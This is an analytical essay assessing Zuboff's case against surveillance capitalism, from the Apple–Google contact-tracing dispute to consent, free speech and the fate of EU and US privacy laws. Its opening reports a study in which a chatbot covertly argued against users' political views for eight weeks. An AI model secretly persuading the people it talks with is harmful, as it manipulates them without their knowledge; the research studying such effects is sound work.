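Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what Zuboff fears. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic and may have argued much less, so the result doesn't prove that secrecy itself makes persuasion weaker. But secrecy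 limits how much a persuader can say, and the amount an AI says seems to be what makes it persuasive.

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters for Zuboff's argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, writes that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. It is hardly objectionable in a democracy for voters to change their minds after hearing arguments, though it may be a concern if only a few companies can supply such arguments in bulk. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior as well as opinion. The evidence outside experiments is thin. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no sign that campaigns or intelligence agencies were getting comparable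 results.

### Apple, Google and the pandemic apps

In the spring of 2020, European governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The phones would exchange random codes over Bluetooth, and each would keep a record of the phones around it. A dispute arose over what should happen when somebody tested positive.

PEPP-PT, a consortium of about 130 specialists with French and German leaders, favored a design in which a health authority's server would receive the contact records and determine whom to warn. Epidemiologists could also learn from the data. A breakaway group, DP-3T, whose leaders included Carmela Troncoso of the Swiss university EPFL, designed a system in which an infected person's phone published only its own codes. Every other phone downloaded the list and checked for matches itself, so no server received a record of who had met whom.

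Both designs needed help from Apple and Google, because an app could not keep Bluetooth running properly in the background without changes to the phone's operating system. On 10 April the two companies announced a system that worked only with the decentralized design. Ministers from Germany, France, Italy and Spain tried to change Apple's mind, and the European commissioner Thierry Breton pressed Tim Cook on a video call, but Apple refused. Germany soon gave in, and Britain followed in June after its own app had technical problems. France went ahead alone with an app that few people used.

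This is Zuboff's best evidence that the companies can overrule elected governments. Apple may have been right about privacy, but Europeans could not vote it out if it was wrong.

But elected representatives were divided. On 17 April the European Parliament demanded that all storage be decentralized. Zuboff calls this "democratic self-evisceration", but the Parliament was still a democratic institution when it disagreed with four ministers. DP-3T also had better reasons than the libertarian distrust of government that she emphasizes. Its members warned that officials or hackers could seize a central database, identify the people in it, or put it to new uses after the pandemic. They noted that many governments were ruling under emergency powers, and Zuboff herself reports that Hungary's government had used the pandemic to rule by decree.

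The DP-3T team admitted that its design required people to trust Apple and Google. Two other scientists at EPFL, Serge Vaudenay and Martin Vuagnoux, thought supporters had oversold the design. They argued that a centralized system requires people to trust a democratic state, while the decentralized one requires them to trust a business.

Zuboff relies partly on six anonymous interviews to show what the companies intended. Two were with data scientists at Apple and Google who had worked on the system, and four were with senior European officials. One of the data scientists told her that it "was always a governance play". She finds it striking that all six reached similar conclusions. But she already knew both data scientists from earlier interviews, and none of the six spoke for DP-3T. Their accounts are useful evidence of what happened in the negotiations but weaker evidence of why Apple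 refused, since she has no internal document to confirm them.

Zuboff also writes that if the companies wanted to fight the pandemic, their efforts were "a categorical failure". She cites a US government audit that found only 26 of 56 states and territories had deployed an app, and found "limited evidence" of any benefit. But she also says American officials lacked the data to measure the benefit, so the audit cannot show that the apps had none.

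Studies of the app in England and Wales, which used the Apple-Google system, suggest that it was not a failure, even at their lowest estimates. According to *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, Wymant and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the app had averted between 100,000 and 900,000 cases. It also produced false alerts that made people isolate for ten days and lose income. In *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, Kendall and colleagues (2023) estimated that the app averted about one million cases, 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. These estimates depend on how much people changed their behavior after a warning, and the plausible range for deaths averted is 4,600 to 13,000.

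Officials sometimes had data even with decentralized apps. Kendall and colleagues could compare the app's effects across local areas, and *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) used notification counts from that app's server. Nobody knows whether a centralized app would have saved more lives.

### Capitalism, the state and the zero-sum claim

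Some of Zuboff's critics on the left think her target should be capitalism itself. Evgeny Morozov argued in his 2019 essay *Capitalism's New Clothes* that she attributes the companies' conduct to the special imperatives of surveillance capitalism when the ordinary pursuit of profit would explain it. Rob Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, traces her view to a business theory she developed with James Maxmin, in which entrepreneurs such as Josiah Wedgwood and Henry Ford succeeded by serving desires that consumers already had. On that theory, capitalism is healthy when companies serve their customers, and surveillance is a departure from the norm. Zuboff did write in *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism* that surveillance had "hijacked" capitalism.

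Zuboff replied in 2022 that the harm comes from particular operations that companies developed at a particular time, not from "the profit motive per se", and that other ways of running a digital economy were possible. Democracies may therefore outlaw surveillance capitalism without abolishing markets, as she had argued in 2019. She is right that many profitable companies do not make their money by predicting behavior. But her account of the News Feed supports Morozov's argument, since Facebook's executives acted because engagement was falling. Tabloid newspapers and cable news had also learned to profit from outrage long before anyone could track their audiences.

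Another objection is that states are partners in surveillance as well as its victims. Zuboff agrees, and includes the security agencies' demand for data in her history. She reports that researchers found bulk collection of personal data in all 13 countries they studied, most of them democracies. American police buy location records that apps have gathered, and Amazon has given them doorbell footage without a warrant or the owner's consent. She calls this merging of private supply and public demand "the fusion scenario".

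Her answer works if democracy means citizens' control over power, because citizens lose when police and companies cooperate. It works less well as an account of a contest between two institutional orders, because the police belong to the democratic state and gain power from the companies' help. Police agencies would still want the data if the companies lost that contest.

Zuboff does least to prove the third premise, that each side gains what the other loses. She notes that the share of the world's population living in autocracies rose from 48% to 68% between 2010 and 2020, as Facebook became a global medium, and calls disinformation on social media a key mechanism. But most of that rise comes from India, which has nearly 18% of the world's people and was reclassified as an autocracy by the V-Dem Institute, which compiled the figures. The Indian government's pressure on journalists and critics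 had much to do with that decision, and Facebook cannot account for all of it.

Surveillance capitalism could also do serious damage to democracy without either one destroying the other. Companies could stay profitable for decades while elected governments remained weaker than they should be. Zuboff compares surveillance capitalism to slavery. Slavery did end in a war that one side had to lose, but before that it coexisted with elected government in the United States for more than seventy years and did terrible harm to the people who were enslaved.

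## The proposal to abolish secret data extraction

Zuboff ends her 2022 article by calling on lawmakers to abolish secret massive-scale data extraction and redefine it as theft. Democracies would then build new public institutions, charters of rights and legal frameworks to govern information. She compares abolition to Hercules' fight with the Hydra, which grew a new head whenever he knocked one off. In her telling, he won by cutting off its one immortal head with a golden sword from Athena. The heads that grow back represent disinformation and the other visible harms, the immortal head represents secret extraction, and a law against it is democracy's "Golden Sword".

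Zuboff calls extraction theft because Google took people's data without asking and then declared it company property. But theft normally means taking property, which owners can sell, and she thinks people cannot sell their right to decide who knows about them. She has also rejected data ownership. In a 2019 *Guardian* interview, she compared it to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old should work. Wiretapping would be a better model, since the law punishes people who secretly listen to a conversation but does not treat the conversation as anyone's property.

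### What a ban would remove

Zuboff expects the benefits to follow the order of her four stages. Without the data, companies could no longer decide who knows about people's lives, and the flood of behavioral signals that she blames for epistemic chaos would stop. Companies would also lose the raw material for detailed predictions and microtargeting, and hackers would have less data to steal. Finally, companies would lose the extra profit from prediction that they use to challenge governments.

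The argument is most convincing for the trade in personal profiles. When someone opens a web page, advertising companies often broadcast details about that person to firms bidding to show them an ad. Zuboff cites an estimate by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that such broadcasts expose the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day. If companies could not collect this information, they could not broadcast it.

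A ban would do less to curb disinformation. Facebook could keep ranking posts by engagement, since people give likes and comments openly. It would also still have a reason to do so, because people who stay longer see more ads, even if the ads aren't targeted.

Zuboff also favors abolition because it applies regardless of content. Fact-checkers and moderators have to judge what people say, while a ban on collection would protect people equally whether they read recipes or conspiracy theories. She calls moderation "hopeless" because it comes after the harm and depends on companies acting against their own interests. Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States supported her point about voluntary measures.

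Zuboff's Harvard colleague Risse disagrees with her about moderation. His 2025 list of epistemic rights includes a right to have governments and companies moderate content so that digital tools do not systematically spread falsehoods. If a ban on extraction left engagement ranking in place, a government that wanted to reduce disinformation would still need similar moderation and would face the censorship disputes that Zuboff hopes to avoid.

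### Why Zuboff rejects regulation

Zuboff thinks some practices, such as slavery and child labor, are so harmful that regulating them makes no sense. She mocks the idea of limiting child labor to "Five hours a day for a five-year-old" and ten for a ten-year-old.

The history of the slave trade supports Zuboff's argument for abolishing secret data extraction rather than regulating it. In 1788 the British Parliament limited how many captives a slave ship could carry, but this did nothing about the wrong of enslaving them. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

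Child labor is a worse example because lawmakers did regulate children's hours. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those aged nine to thirteen to nine hours a day. It also provided for a small number of inspectors, and later laws raised the minimum age. US federal law still lets fourteen-year-olds work three hours on a school day in some jobs, though not in factories. This history suggests that regulation can lead to abolition, and that even a ban needs inspectors and rules about who is covered.

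The two comparisons also differ from data collection in that owning even one person is wrong, while a shop can record a purchase without doing anything wrong. Zuboff acknowledges this by limiting her ban to collection that is secret and massive. Someone would have to decide what counts as secret and massive, which is the kind of work regulators do.

Her other evidence is the leaked 2021 memo in which privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising products team compared the company's data to ink poured into a lake. They expected a "tsunami" of new regulation and doubted Facebook could comply. Its advertising models used 15,000 features, or pieces of information about users. One feature, which recorded whether someone had moved to a new city, drew on about 6,000 data tables.

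Zuboff concludes that regulation cannot work on a system incapable of complying. But a factory that does not know what is in its wastewater is still subject to pollution law. Since before Facebook existed, European law has required companies to collect data only for specified purposes, yet the company built its systems without a reliable way to keep to those purposes. This failure is a reason for regulators to enforce the law earlier and more strictly.

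The engineers also thought the problem could be fixed. They proposed a system to track Facebook's data, and estimated that building it would take several years and a large investment. Facebook told Motherboard, the news site that published the memo, that the document left out the company's existing privacy controls and did not show that the company was breaking the law.

The memo does support a narrower version of Zuboff's position, that rules about collection are easier to enforce than rules about use. If Facebook cannot trace data once it is in the lake, regulators cannot easily check how the company uses it. They can more easily check whether an app sends out a user's location, because outside researchers can test the app on a phone.

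Illinois, for example, has regulated data extraction itself. A 2008 state law requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law, and in November 2021 it announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The law may not have been its only reason for doing so.

### Consent

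Millions of people click "accept" when a website asks to track them, so it is unclear whether the tracking is still secret. Zuboff dismisses such consent as a "fiction of choice", because what people knowingly share is insignificant next to what companies capture and infer without their knowledge. A Silicon Valley data scientist told her that software designers now assume they should collect all data. In a later essay, Zuboff described the internet as a "surveillance prison" with no exit, which suggests the further reply that consent means little when people cannot realistically refuse.

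These are good reasons to distrust consent given by a click, but they stretch the meaning of "secret". A bank's fraud software scans millions of card payments to predict which ones a thief has made. Few customers know how it works or what it infers about them, yet they would be worse off without it. Zuboff could exempt the bank on the grounds that it uses the data to protect the customer's own account, so the data is not behavioral surplus. That distinction is sensible, but it depends more on why the data is collected than on whether the collection is secret.

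In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans either to accept tracking for ads on Facebook and Instagram or to pay a monthly fee. If secrecy is what makes extraction wrong, offering this choice openly should remove much of the wrong. But Zuboff says the right to decide who knows is inalienable, which would mean that no one can trade it for a free account.

Zuboff cites the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin on inalienability, whose work suggests how the right could work. Radin described things that people may give away but not sell. In most countries, for example, a person may donate a kidney to a stranger but not sell it. The same rule for data would let a patient give her medical records to a cancer study but would stop Meta from accepting tracking as payment. Zuboff does not state this rule explicitly, and she would also need to limit gifts, since a user could otherwise "give" a company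 everything.

Even someone who carefully limits the data they share can reveal something about other people. A man who sends his DNA to a testing company also discloses part of his sister's. Risse covers such cases by treating people as "collective knowns", whom society should protect when companies find patterns in data about groups. Zuboff's right to decide belongs to individuals, so it does not easily cover information that several people share.

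### Free speech

Zuboff answers free-speech objections by citing the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who points out that the First Amendment restricts only the government. Facebook therefore cannot claim that the Constitution requires it to carry everyone's posts. But a ban on extraction would be a government act, so the companies could challenge it in court.

Opponents of the proposal could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. The majority treated creating and sharing information as speech, and objected that Vermont had singled out marketing while letting others use the same records. It suggested that a law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified cases would have been easier to defend.

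A general ban might do better in court than a ban aimed at advertisers, and Zuboff's emphasis on neutrality would help. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court accepted that preventing mass data collection was a reason unrelated to content, though the decision depended on the threat from a foreign adversary. But a general ban would also restrict more people with good reasons to collect data, including researchers and reporters, and every exception for them would make the law look less neutral.

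### Advertising and public health

Advertising pays for much of what people use for free online, but Zuboff argues that a digital economy can work without surveillance, as Google's early search ads did.

Estimates of the lost ad revenue vary widely. In 2020, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioral targeting earned 52% less than comparable ads. In 2019, Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found that a tracking cookie raised a publisher's revenue by only about 4%. Both studies looked at markets in which advertisers could still choose targeted ads. Under a ban, advertisers would probably move some of their spending on targeted ads back to untargeted ads.

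In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue the next year as a result. Meta's revenue fell 1% in 2022 and grew 16% in 2023. But Meta could still use the data from its own services, which Zuboff's ban would restrict. Smaller publishers might have more trouble. Zuboff cites a 2017 finding by Princeton researchers that news sites had more trackers than sites in any other industry they studied. She wants to rebuild journalism, so her plan needs another way to fund it.

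Public health is a difficult case for a different reason, because Zuboff defends large-scale data collection there. She sympathizes with the European officials who wanted health authorities to receive contact records during the pandemic, and she notes that health agencies have long used individual case data to fight diseases such as smallpox. Such collection is consistent with a ban on *secret* extraction if the agency says openly what it collects. She mentions protections that people lacked in 2020, including strict limits on what the data can be used for and laws that expire.

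Data can be collected openly but without consent. Doctors in many countries, for example, must report a case of tuberculosis whether or not the patient agrees. If Zuboff accepts this, the right to decide who knows has to give way when the public need is great enough, and somebody has to judge that need. Her ban would therefore require the balancing of interests that she denied was at stake in the Google Spain case.

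### What happened to the laws Zuboff welcomed

In 2022 Zuboff thought abolition was becoming more likely and named several laws and proposals as signs of progress. The main European laws have since taken effect, while the American proposals she named have stalled or expired.

| Measure | What happened | Does it touch extraction? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Fully applicable since February 2024 | Mostly its effects: platforms may not target ads by profiling children or by using sensitive data such as religion |
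| EU Digital Markets Act | Binding on the largest companies since March 2024 | Partly: they need consent to combine personal data from separate services |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with its first bans from February 2025 | In narrow cases, such as scraping faces to build recognition databases and reading emotions at work or school |
| US bill to ban surveillance advertising (2022) | Died when that Congress ended in January 2023 | Mostly its use: advertisers could not have targeted people with personal data |
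| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Passed a House committee 53–2 in 2022 but died with that Congress; a successor stalled in 2024 | Yes: it would have limited collection, though it allowed targeted ads unless people opted out |
| Federal Trade Commission rulemaking on commercial surveillance | No proposed rule by January 2025, when the chair who started it left | Potentially: the agency asked the public about collection itself |

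Despite the federal failures, the United States has adopted some limits on the data trade. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to bar the data broker X-Mode from selling sensitive location data. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2025 goes further. It limits companies to collecting what they reasonably need for a product the customer has asked for, and it bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent. The Maryland law is closer to Zuboff's proposal than anything in the table.

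Regulation has substantially changed Meta's ad tracking in Europe, but this took nearly eight years. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, Meta claimed that tracking people for ads was part of its contract with them. The Irish regulator fined it €390 million for this in January 2023, and Meta later made users choose between being tracked and paying. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it another €200 million under the Digital Markets Act because users still had no free choice. Meta then agreed to offer an option with less personalized ads from January 2026, though it could still collect some data from people who chose it.

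European governments are now considering looser rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package that would cut companies' costs by amending the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but make it easier to train AI. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

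The Irish minister Helen McEntee, quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), said the agreement would maintain high standards of privacy, but the campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation", which is close to Zuboff's language. Unlike the Digital Services Act's advertising rules, this proposal directly concerns what data companies may take. It also shows that legislators can weaken protections they once celebrated, and they could do the same to a ban on extraction.

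### The missing institutions

Zuboff says very little about what should follow abolition. She asks which institutions, rights and laws a democratic information society needs, but she does not name an agency, a penalty or a threshold for "massive" collection. She presents the article as the "first page of a new chapter" and leaves these details to later work.

She has continued that work at Harvard, where in 2024 she and Risse began a program named after the article. At a panel there on 16 October 2025, she repeated that democracies must abolish the mechanisms of surveillance capitalism, not merely regulate them. According to Yoder, who reported on the event for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, Zuboff argued that recent executive orders still followed the 1997 white paper's principle that the private sector should lead. She also said that the share of the world's people living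 in democracies fell from 51% in 2004 to 28% in 2024, and added, "This is causality." Like her 2022 figures on autocracy, these show only that the two trends coincided.

Another speaker, Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was more specific about institutions. She proposed regional public AI laboratories, a national registry of high-risk AI systems, independent audits, and stronger privacy protections for workers managed by software. None of these would stop a weather app from selling its users' locations, but auditors and public laboratories would give a government some of the expertise it would need to enforce a ban.
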